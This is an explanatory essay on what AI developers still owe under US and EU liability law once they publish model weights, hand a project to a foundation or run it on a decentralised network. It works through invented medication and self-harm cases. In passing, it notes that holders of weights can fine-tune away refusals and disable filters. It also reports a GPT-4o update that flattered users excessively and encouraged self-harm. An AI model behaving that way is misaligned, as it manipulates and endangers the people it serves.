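# What AI Developers Still Owe After Giving Up Control of a System

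## What does a developer give up when it distributes control, and what does it keep?

An AI developer gives up control of a system when it deliberately gives other people the power to run, change or stop it. It can publish the model for anyone to download, transfer the project to a non-profit foundation, or let a network of strangers run it on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists several good reasons for doing so: organisations with sensitive data can run a downloaded model on their own premises, researchers can examine its internals, and small firms can build on it without paying to train their own.

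If the model later harms someone and the developer can no longer correct it, what the developer still owes in the United States and the European Union depends on tort law, the law on defective products, and recent statutes on AI. Tort law decides when one person must compensate another for harm.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. Unlike ordinary software, which programmers write line by line, the weights are produced by training, a process that the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model the opening of a sentence, compares the predicted next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly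 better. After a vast number of rounds, the weights hold the model's abilities in a form that people largely cannot read. The developer can test the model, but outsiders discover some abilities only after release, when they find better ways to draw them out.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behavior. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, answer legal questions or refuse to help build a weapon. Someone else can use the same technique to remove the refusals. Many developers also add filters outside the model to screen questions and answers, but anyone who has the weights can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data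 can also wear down a model's safety training by accident, according to Tse and colleagues.

### Three ways of giving up control

Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer publishes. People often call such models "open source", although most developers don't release the training data or training code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats publishing the weights as the decisive point on a long scale of openness. Before that point, the developer can still change its filters, cut off a customer or close the service. Afterwards, people can copy, alter and pass on the model without the developer's knowledge.

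In a foundation handover, the developer transfers a project's governance, name or assets to a separate non-profit. Most powers over the project survive the handover, because somebody is still in charge. The contract determines how much the foundation receives, and may transfer the trademark and the download page but not the staff or the training records. If the model's weights are already public, the foundation receives only the powers the developer still had.

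Decentralised operation means running or training a system across many machines that belong to different owners, so that no single party can stop it. This is narrower than "distributed compute", which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines as any use of several processors, servers or data centres on one job. Large AI companies routinely distribute compute inside their own buildings.

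A developer can combine these acts, for example by publishing the weights first and handing the project to a foundation a year later.

### Which powers go and which remain

Publishing a model's weights makes its release harder to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it runs on its own servers. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse the release.

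A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again, because a copy on somebody's disk works without any connection to the developer, and its owner can easily make more. Taking down the official page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies, which is why attempts to withdraw published models have failed.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor use, limit how fast people use the model, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded, but keeps them over the copies it still hosts.

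The table compares the main powers across the three ways of giving up control. The entries on handovers describe a full transfer, and a narrower contract would leave the developer with more of these powers.

| Power | Open-weight release | Foundation handover | Decentralised operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Lost for downloaded copies | Passes to the foundation, for any service it runs | Lost; a machine's owner sees at most the work done there |
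| Block a user | Lost for downloaded copies | Passes to the foundation, for any service it runs | Lost, unless the network's rules provide for it |
| Force an update | Lost; each holder decides | Passes to the foundation, for any service it runs | Lost; the machine owners decide |
| Shut copies down | Lost | The foundation can close its own service, but not downloaded copies | Lost; the system stops only when enough owners stop |
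| Knowledge of the training | Kept | Kept, and shared as far as the developer hands over its records | Kept for training that the developer did itself |
| Official download page | Kept | Passes to the foundation | Kept, if the developer runs one |
| Name | Kept | Passes to the foundation | Kept, though the network may use its own |
| Licence | Kept for new releases; permission already given normally lasts | Passes with the developer's rights | Kept for new releases; permission already given normally lasts |
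| Later versions | Kept | Pass to the foundation | Kept for the developer's own; the network may train others |
| Any hosted copy | Kept, with full control over it | Passes, unless the developer reserves one | Kept, outside the network |

The powers in the lower half of the table are weaker than those in the upper half, but they are still useful. A developer can publish a corrected version and post a warning where people download the system, although neither helps a user whose supplier ignores it. It can also prohibit certain uses in the licence, but those terms are often missing when somebody uploads a modified version, and the developer must find out who broke them before it can enforce them.

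The developer also keeps some ability to see how its model is used. Tse and colleagues suggest that it study abuse of comparable hosted systems, examine modified versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with others in the field. Researchers can sometimes infer which original model a modified one came from, or detect a mark hidden in the weights, but a determined person can defeat both methods. All of this works better for popular public versions than for a private copy on a criminal's computer. Hosting sites can do more than the developer here because they can check who uploads and downloads models.

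Knowledge may be the most important thing a developer keeps. The developer knows better than anyone else what went into the training and which tests the model failed. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises each organisation to take on the safety tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or much more of either than others in the value chain. On that principle, a developer could have duties to investigate and inform long after it lost the power to intervene.

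Decisions made before release also affect every copy. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable protections known, because later users cannot restore an ability the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information themselves. The developer also chooses how quickly to release the model. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to a wider public through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

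### An invented case

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model using 6×10²⁴ arithmetic operations (several AI laws use the number of operations to decide which developers have extra duties). It publishes the weights for free download. Somebody else, the modifier, fine-tunes the model to answer health questions and posts the result, which becomes popular. Other firms, the deployers, build it into apps. Eight months after the release, the company learns that the fine-tuned version gives dangerous advice about medication. It does not yet know whether its own training or the modifier's caused this.

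In one variant, the company has already transferred the project to a foundation, which owns the name and the download page. In another, independent machine owners run the model and its fine-tuned version on a network that nobody can switch off.

### The legal ideas

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, because it covers every activity with a foreseeable risk of injury. But American courts allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a patient poisoned by a wrong dose has a much stronger claim than one who only lost money.

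Carelessness is also hard to prove, because the evidence is usually inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model clearly malfunctioned. This would help less against the company in the medication case, where the malfunction appears in a version that someone else altered.

Under strict product liability, the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm caused by a defect in it, however careful they were. In American law, a product may be defective because a particular item departs from its design, because the design itself is too dangerous, or because a necessary warning is missing. Under European law's more general test, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly counts software as a product, but American courts have not settled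 whether it is one. Even if they decide that it is, Ramakrishnan expects product liability to miss many open-weight releases, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. The law professor Bryan Choi, however, argues against special treatment for open source.

Under either kind of liability, the injured person must prove causation by showing first that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or the defect, and second that the link between them is close enough for the law to count. In the medication case, the fine-tuned version could not exist without the company's weights, but that alone does not meet even the first requirement, because the injured person must trace the harm to the company's carelessness or to a defect in its model. If they can, the second requirement turns the dispute to whether the modifier's work, and the deployers' decision to sell the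 fine-tuned version to patients, leave the company too far removed from the injury.

The last distinction is between duties at release and duties after it. Whether the company met its duty at release depends on what it knew, or should have found out, on the day it published, and on whether publishing in that way was reasonable. Its post-release duties cover what it must do afterwards, such as monitor, warn, patch, withdraw or report. The company might have tested and released its model carefully and still be at fault for keeping silent in the eighth month, or it might have been careless at release and then done everything possible to limit the damage. Losing control matters mainly for the post-release duties, because the company still had every power in the table on the day of release.

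### Control or choice

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant decision. He makes the developer responsible for training, testing and release; the hosting site for file checks and information about a model's origin; the firm that builds a product for permissions and human approval; and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this with Drupal, where a person who runs a fraudulent website, rather than the Drupal project, answers for the fraud. But when somebody reports a security flaw in the code, the project prepares a fix in private, publishes it with an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade, though it cannot make them do so. Buytaert's example therefore includes work after release by people who do not control the copies in use, so on a fair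 reading his principle does not excuse a developer from everything that happens later.

Derek Slater (2026) reaches a similar position from recent legislation in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. California had required providers of operating systems to collect users' ages, a rule that suited Apple or Microsoft but made little sense for volunteers who give away code. Legislators then exempted those who distribute software under licences that let others copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater concludes that duties should match an actor's real knowledge and control, and should not broadly require developers to police later uses. This principle depends heavily on knowledge as well as control, and in the eighth month the company in the invented case has knowledge but little control.

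The technology industry defended open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should tie protections to demonstrated harms. The letter is good evidence that the industry accepts this loss of control. It does not propose who should compensate an injured person, and someone who opposes a ban could hold almost any view on that question.

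The opposing view holds the developer responsible for the release itself. When it published the model, the developer had full control, knew it was about to lose that control for good, and could foresee that others would alter the model. Its later lack of control is a poor excuse because it resulted from the developer's own decision. Ramakrishnan makes the legal case for this view, arguing that the duty of reasonable care covers open-weight release just as it covers careless storage of weights that thieves then steal. That does not make every release wrongful. Publication helps independent safety research and may weaken monopolies, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because a court can weigh these public benefits against the risks.

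In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, draws on the same facts to call for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He denies ever seeking a ban on open weights.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Buytaert counts release among the decisions a developer controls, and accepts that for a truly catastrophic model it could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. Both sides can agree that a company that publishes carelessly should answer for it. They disagree about what a company owes after a careful release. If responsibility depends on present control, the modifier and the deployers are the first to be held responsible in the medication case, and the company owes at most what its remaining powers allow, perhaps a warning on its download page.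 If the decision to give up control also counts, a court may also ask whether the company should have foreseen medical versions of its model and arranged, before publishing, a way to reach the people who would rely on them. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of a company that publishes such models, treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question.

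## Does giving a model away free of charge remove liability for it?

A developer that publishes a model free of charge normally attaches a licence that permits others to use, copy and change it. Nearly all software licences, including the MIT and Apache licences that many developers choose for their weights, contain three clauses that protect the author. Under an "as is" clause, the author promises nothing about quality. A waiver of warranty removes the promises that the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A limitation of liability excludes or caps the damages a user can claim. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) explains that the pioneers of free software wanted to put in writing what most people assume about a gift, which is that nobody gets a refund if it disappoints.

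### What the licence can and cannot do

These clauses work well between a developer and a business that uses its model. If a deployer's app fails and customers leave, the deployer will struggle to recover its losses because it accepted the licence. Since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly held software users to their contracts, particularly when the users lost only money. Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law seldom offers a remedy when bad code causes only economic harm. Giving the model away free does not necessarily undo the licence either. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a federal appeals court refused to presume that an open-source licence lacks an economic bargain just because no money changes hands.

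The licence between a model's developer and the firm that built an app does not bind a patient who takes the wrong dose on the app's advice, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The patient may have agreed to the app's own terms, but not to that licence. The developer and the firm can decide how to divide a loss between themselves, but they cannot waive the patient's claim.

Physical injury weakens the disclaimer even against a person who accepted it. According to the scholarship Choi reviews, contractual limits on software liability generally displace tort claims unless somebody suffers physical harm, and some courts refuse to enforce terms they consider unreasonable for consumers. The licence is therefore most useful against a business that lost money and least useful against an injured stranger. But if the patient recovers damages from the deployer, the licence may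 still stop the deployer from recovering that money from the developer.

### Commercial distribution in American law

Even if the licence doesn't bar a claim, the injured person still needs a legal basis for it. Ramakrishnan examines the options through a hypothetical case in which a developer publishes a model's weights without adequately testing how the model treats vulnerable users. A teenager downloads a copy, and the model's replies lead the teenager to self-harm.

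Strict product liability applies only if the model counts as a product. American courts disagree about whether software qualifies, though some recent decisions favor injured people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products but allowed negligence claims against them to proceed.

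The developer must also have sold or distributed the product commercially. Courts often consult the Restatements on this point. These are influential summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* applies to anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Under § 20(b), commercial distribution includes providing products without selling them, if the purpose is to promote the use of those products or some other commercial activity. A cosmetics company that hands out free shampoo to win customers fits this description.

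The same reasoning could cover a free model. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that publishes weights to "commoditize the complement", which means making one good cheap or free so that people buy more of another good that goes with it. For example, a company that rents out computing power gains customers when anyone can obtain a capable model to run on it. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that such a release is a commercial distribution. If the developer had no such commercial motive, the release almost certainly is not a commercial distribution, and the teenager has no claim in strict product liability.

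The teenager can sue for negligence in either situation, because the developer in the example failed to take reasonable care. The developer owes that duty unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

Courts could avoid the question of motive by extending strict liability to every release, as some states have extended it from sales to leases. Ramakrishnan advises against this because it would also cover hobbyists. Suppose a developer publishes, without commercial motive, a model that reveals the location of nearby tall buildings even to users who show clear signs of suicidal intent. A hobbyist downloads it, builds it into a larger application and puts that online for the public. Strict liability applies to everyone in a product's chain of distribution, so if the developer is strictly liable despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist is too, which seems much harder to justify.

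A court could make an exception for the hobbyist, since two common reasons for strict liability hardly apply. A hobbyist can do little to make the original model safer and cannot spread the cost of compensation over many customers. A third reason, that the injured person may have no one else to claim against, might still apply if the developer cannot be reached. Ramakrishnan worries that a series of such exceptions would make the law on AI products hard to predict.

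An injured person who cannot rely on strict liability loses less than the term suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that the American tests for defective designs and missing warnings are often close to negligence in substance, because both compare risks with benefits or precautions. But the burden of proof can differ. In a negligence case, it stays with the injured person. Under California's standard jury instruction on risky designs, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm.

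Free release also makes causation harder to prove. A developer that hosts its own model can keep records of use, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded copy. The victims of a cyberattack may therefore be unable to show which model the attacker used, which gives a developer concerned only with its legal exposure a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law at least gives developers an incentive against this, because a court is more likely to find a developer careless if it chose open release without adequate reason, whereas under strict liability the reasons for the choice are irrelevant. That incentive is weak when victims cannot connect the harm to any particular model. It is stronger when there is some evidence of the connection, because American courts often accept weaker proof of causation from someone who has strong proof of carelessness.

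### Charity, donated food and donated blood

Judges or legislators could still decide that open release is too valuable to burden with negligence claims. Choi (2026) opposes such an exception in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*. Choi observes that critics of open models have focused on whether those models deserve the label "open source", tacitly assuming that the label brings immunity. In Choi's view, that assumption rests on charitable immunity, a doctrine that once protected American charities from tort claims but that most states have abandoned.

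Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and about forty states eventually had it. Most dropped it from the 1940s onwards. Judges found it strange that a charity escaped liability when a generous individual who made the same mistake did not. Liability insurance had also become easier to buy, and courts had grown more concerned with compensating victims. Choi concludes that a good purpose does not excuse careless work, whether the gift is medical care or code.

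Donated food and blood are closer to published software, because other people use them out of the giver's sight. American judges never gave food donors a special exemption. When charitable immunity faded, state legislators feared that companies would throw surplus food away rather than risk a lawsuit, so California passed a protective law in 1977 and every other state had one within ten years. None of these laws removed all liability. California kept donors liable for gross negligence (roughly, especially bad carelessness), and some states kept them liable for ordinary negligence. A 1996 federal act protects people who give apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or do harm on purpose.

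Blood was a harder case because it could carry infections, such as hepatitis, that tests at the time could not reliably detect. A few courts applied strict liability, as they would to spoiled food. Most refused, and nearly every state legislature ruled it out, since transfusions save lives and even a careful blood bank could not guarantee clean blood. But the legislatures left negligence claims in place, and Choi cites evidence that this mattered. In the late 1960s, researchers developed a cheap way to eliminate hepatitis B from plasma, yet the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s.

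Choi derives a rule from this history for people who give away code, and extends it in principle to open-weight models. Contributors would be liable only for gross negligence or professional negligence. Professional negligence is judged against the customary practice of the profession, not a jury's own idea of reasonable care. Hosting platforms such as GitHub would have separate duties, which might include checking contributors' identities and scanning code for known flaws. Researchers who share code for academic discussion would be exempt, though they would preferably share it on platforms that keep it apart from code meant for real use.

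Choi's comparison shows that American law can encourage gifts without excusing careless givers, but it is less helpful for working out what care means for a model. Food donors can follow detailed safety codes, while programmers, as Choi concedes, still disagree about what good practice is. A defective model can also harm more people than a bad batch of food, because it can reach everyone who uses an app built on it. The blood cases also mostly involve blood banks and hospitals, since patients rarely sued individual donors. A company that trains a large model resembles the blood bank more than the donor. It has staff, money and the means to test what it distributes, so it has a weaker claim to a relaxed standard than the volunteers Choi mainly discusses.

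Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes special treatment, but argues mainly from copyright, contract and privacy law. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, gives the example of a Meta model that had memorised a Harry Potter book. Atkinson argues that every download of the model was probably a distribution of the book, and that Meta's inability to correct the copies is no excuse, because the difficulty of obeying a law is no defence for breaking it.

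The argument applies only partly to injuries. Distributing a book without authorisation is a wrong as soon as it happens, however careful the distributor was. In a negligence claim, a company that cannot recall the copies can still be liable for releasing them, but only if it did so carelessly.

Atkinson would exempt scientific research on four conditions. The institution must be a non-profit, and its main purpose must be research rather than product development. It must release its work only for non-commercial use, under a licence that requires people to share their own versions on the same terms. It must also limit access to verified researchers. A model that anybody can download fails the last condition, so the exemption would not cover an open-weight release, even by a university. Anyone who does not meet the conditions could ask a democratic body for an exemption.

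### The case for protecting volunteers

Supporters of a liability shield start from the people who write most open-source software. Many of them work unpaid, have neither insurance nor a company to protect their savings, and could have kept their code to themselves. Choi, who sets out this case before rejecting blanket immunity, cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer. Choi also cites an estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source code did not exist. If even a few important maintainers withdrew for fear of lawsuits, many products that depend on their work could break.

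The XZ Utils affair shows what a liability rule might require of an unpaid maintainer. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, as a hobby. From 2021, an unknown party using the name "JiaT75" gained trust by making useful contributions, while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin gave JiaT75 the power to change the code in January 2023. In February 2024, JiaT75 issued an update with a hidden backdoor, which the developer Andres Freund noticed before it spread widely. Under ordinary negligence, a jury might have had to decide whether a tired volunteer should have seen through a patient and skilled deception. A gross negligence standard would probably protect Collin without protecting a maintainer who knowingly ignored the backdoor.

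Fear of liability can deter people even when lawsuits are rare. Supporters of the 1996 food donation act could point to Walmart, which had withheld food because it feared liability. Yet a review ten years later, which Choi cites, found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the act. A statute that clearly states when contributors are protected may therefore help even if courts would seldom have found them liable.

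The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed tiered liability shields for open-source AI, which would protect some developers more than others. The value of the scheme depends on how it assigns tiers. If tiers depend on the licence, a large company can obtain protection by choosing the right one. Tiers based on the developer's resources, whether the developer is paid, and the model's risk would better fit the argument about volunteers. Congress drew a similar distinction in the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which limits the liability of individuals who volunteer for non-profits but not that of the organisations themselves.

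On these arguments, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home has a much stronger case for protection from liability than the company that trained it. Lawmakers could protect hobbyists without making open release itself a ground for immunity.

### The European exclusion for open-source software

European legislators have settled by statute some of what American courts still dispute. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the maker supplies it. Giving a model away does not in itself remove liability, because a company can place a product on the market "in return for payment or free of charge" as long as it acts in the course of a commercial activity. The Directive's strict liability then covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological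 harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. According to Recital 14, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do. They also explain that putting open-source software on a public repository counts as placing it on the market only if the developer does so commercially, and that supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial.

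The same recital treats supply as commercial if the developer charges a price, or if it asks for personal data and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Suppose a company requires a name and an email address before each download. If it uses the addresses to advertise, it has supplied the model commercially. If it uses them only to send security fixes, it probably has not, and it also has a way to reach those people later.

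Liability is harder to determine when a company publishes weights without charge or registration and also sells access to the same model on its own servers. No article of the directive mentions this arrangement. Recital 26 treats free products in a sponsoring campaign as commercial because supplying them still has a business character, reasoning that resembles § 20(b) of the American Restatement. The company would reply that uploading open-source software to a repository is not commercial in itself. A court in the European Union could accept that argument if the upload had little to do with the company's business, but would have more trouble accepting it if the free weights served to attract customers to the paid service.

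Many open-weight models may also fail to qualify as "free and open-source". Recital 14 describes openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute the software. A developer that publishes weights but keeps its training code and data private offers only part of this, and even less if its licence forbids certain uses. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise sorting AI into open and closed as an oversimplification carried over from open-source software.

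The label may matter less than it seems, however, because the European Union's rules provide a second defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. A non-commercial developer with a restrictive licence could rely on this defence, but would have to prove it. A developer might also argue, though the argument looks weak, that weights are not a product at all, since recital 13 excludes information and "the mere source code of software". The legislators did not mention weights by name, but weights determine what a working AI system does, which makes them more than a text that programmers read.

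When a company sells a product containing non-commercial free software, recital 15 of the European Union's directive places liability for defects in that software on the company, not the software's author, even if the defect was there from the start. If the author supplied the component commercially, both can be liable for the full amount, and the injured person may choose whom to sue. A small software firm can agree in advance with the company using its component that the company will not recover from the firm any compensation it pays.

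No such agreement affects the injured person's claim. Article 15 requires every EU country to ensure that contracts cannot limit or exclude liability to that person under the Directive. An "as is" clause therefore does not block a claim under the Directive, even from a user who downloaded the model and accepted its licence. American rules give weaker protection. The exclusion for non-commercial software removes only the strict liability that the Directive creates, so national laws on carelessness still apply.

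The Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line with it. An injured person relies on those national laws, because a European Union directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties between private parties. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law consistently with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the Directive directly against a private company. Member states may not make their laws stricter or more lenient overall, but they may decide some questions, such as how much to award for pain and suffering and whether to keep existing rules that hold a maker liable for a defect nobody could have discovered at the time.

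### The medication case

In the invented case, which directive applies depends first on when the company published its weights. If it made them available in Europe before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive still governs them, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive's definition of a product includes software. People may still be downloading a model in 2028 that was published in November 2026. The company would argue that only its first publication counts, because the new Directive defines "placing on the market" as the first time a product is made available there. If the modifier publishes a version later, that version may have its own publication date for this purpose.

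The table assumes that everyone published after the new rules began. It compares only how each party supplied the model, not the effect of the modifier's changes.

| Who supplied the model | US strict product liability | US negligence | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to attract customers to its paid service | Arguable under § 20(b), if software is a product | Applies | Probably applies |
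| The company, with no commercial motive | Almost certainly does not apply | Applies, unless courts create an exception | Does not apply |
| The modifier, as a hobby | Almost certainly does not apply | Applies, unless courts create an exception | Does not apply |
| A deployer that sells the app | Applies, if software is a product | Applies | Applies, even to defects in free components |

An American patient would probably sue the deployer first and then consider a negligence claim against the company. Neither the licence nor the fact that the model was free would defeat that claim. The patient would need to show what the company did wrong, perhaps that it knew people would use its model for health questions and never tested how reliably the model handled doses. Strong evidence of wrongdoing could persuade a court to accept weaker evidence that the missing tests caused the injury.

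A patient in Europe has an easier claim against the deployer, which is liable for the whole app, including any parts it got for free. If the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that it probably existed, and the deployer must then rebut that presumption. The company's motive for publishing the weights matters if the deployer is bankrupt. If the company published them to win customers, it may have to pay without any proof of carelessness. If it published them only for research, the patient must prove fault under national law or hope that the country has a compensation fund, which the European Union's directive allows but does not require.

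## Who answers once someone else has changed or misused the model?

A company that published its weights carelessly may still have a strong defence that somebody else did the damage. For example, a criminal might have used the model to attack a hospital's computers, or a modifier might have retrained it badly, without the company's involvement. American courts mostly ask whether the company should have expected the other person's act. Under European product law, the defence depends on where the defect came from and how much the other person changed the product.

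### Foreseeable acts in American negligence law

American lawyers call the other person's conduct an intervening act. If a court finds the act so independent of the defendant's carelessness that the defendant should no longer be liable for the result, it becomes a "superseding cause" and the claim fails. This defence has narrowed over time. In *Reenders v. City of Ontario* (1977), the California Court of Appeal accepted that an intervening act does not excuse a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it when acting carelessly. For an open-weight release, that means the day of publication, so a use that became predictable only later does not count as foreseeable.

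The same reasoning applies to crimes. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if conduct is careless because of what someone else might do, the defendant is not excused when that person does it, even if the act is a crime. A caretaker who leaves the master keys to a block of flats in an open lobby cannot use a burglary as an excuse, because the risk of burglary is the reason for locking up the keys.

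Suppose a company's own tests show that its model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital network once someone removes its refusals. Under Section 449, if that danger made publishing the model careless, the attacker's crime does not excuse the company. The section would not help someone poisoned by a relative who had asked the same model how to do it, unless poisoning was also one of the dangers that made the release careless.

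The injured person must still prove that the release was careless, and showing that the crime was foreseeable is not enough. Car dealers can foresee that some customers will drive badly, yet courts have ruled that dealers have no duty to check for a driving licence. Ramakrishnan explains that judges use these "no duty" rulings to keep ordinary, socially accepted sales out of the hands of juries. Developers would ask for the same treatment, and some of Ramakrishnan's examples support them. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. In another, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. It seems implausible that either developer should be liable just for releasing a useful tool.

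People who modify a model carelessly raise a similar problem. The Supreme Court of California has applied § 447 of the first *Restatement*, under which another person's negligence does not excuse a defendant who should have realised that somebody might act that way. A company that publishes a general-purpose model expects people to fine-tune it, and some of them will do it badly. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that supplies weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to suspect the university of carelessness.

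The comparison is imperfect because the company in the medication case never chose the person who modified its model. It had no particular reason to distrust that person, but it checked nobody and could expect a few of its thousands of downloaders to be careless. The patient therefore has a stronger case based on the company's failure to test the model on doses, or its failure to admit that it hadn't, because these affected every downloader.

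Judges also worry about whether companies can insure against this kind of liability. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for harm from other companies' products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against the risks of every product that might contain the component. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is even stronger for general-purpose models, which people can misuse in far more ways than a valve or a pump. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has gone further and argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan considers that position indefensible, but leaves open how far a developer's liability for misuse should extend.

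### The stolen anthrax

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to addresses in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the United States government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from their laboratories and that poor security had allowed somebody to take it. According to her complaint, samples had been missing from the Army's laboratory in Maryland as early as 1992.

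The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked the Supreme Court of Florida whether state law imposed a duty. In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (Anstead, 2008), the Florida court ruled by four votes to one that a laboratory handling extremely dangerous materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to keep unauthorised people from getting hold of them.

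American law rarely requires people to protect strangers from criminals. The court treated this case differently because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, which created a new danger. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act with reasonable care, and must take more care when the danger is greater. Anstead added that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was out.

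The court also approved an earlier Florida decision about a British tourist attacked while in a rental car. The car's number plate identified it as a rental, and the tourist argued that the company should have known that criminals in parts of Miami looked for such plates. The claim could go ahead even though the company had no special duty to protect its customer.

Justice Wells, who dissented, would have applied the rules on strict liability for extremely dangerous activities. Those rules protect only people the laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed, and Wells thought this group did not include the whole public. On that view, many victims of a published model would have no claim, because a developer cannot tell in advance who they will be.

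The Florida court decided only that a duty existed. Maureen Stevens still had to prove carelessness and causation. Nearly three years later, in its *Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011), the government argued, among other things, that she could not show that its conduct had in fact caused the death. She could allege that the strain of anthrax pointed to the Army's laboratory, but harm done with a downloaded model may leave no similar clue to where the model came from.

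### How release differs from theft

The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that fails to stop a thief from copying its unpublished weights. Ramakrishnan cites *Stevens* for that situation and observes that courts often allow such claims when somebody steals a dangerous thing and the resulting harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. Ramakrishnan would also hold a developer liable if it gave a dangerous model to an outside tester without proper checks and a dishonest employee of the tester stole it.

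An injured person has an easier argument in one respect when the developer publishes the weights itself. The laboratories could say that they tried to keep the anthrax in, but a developer that publishes its weights intends strangers to have them. It can hardly object that the law is requiring it to rescue people from a danger it did not create. It also has no theft to blame, only the later misuse.

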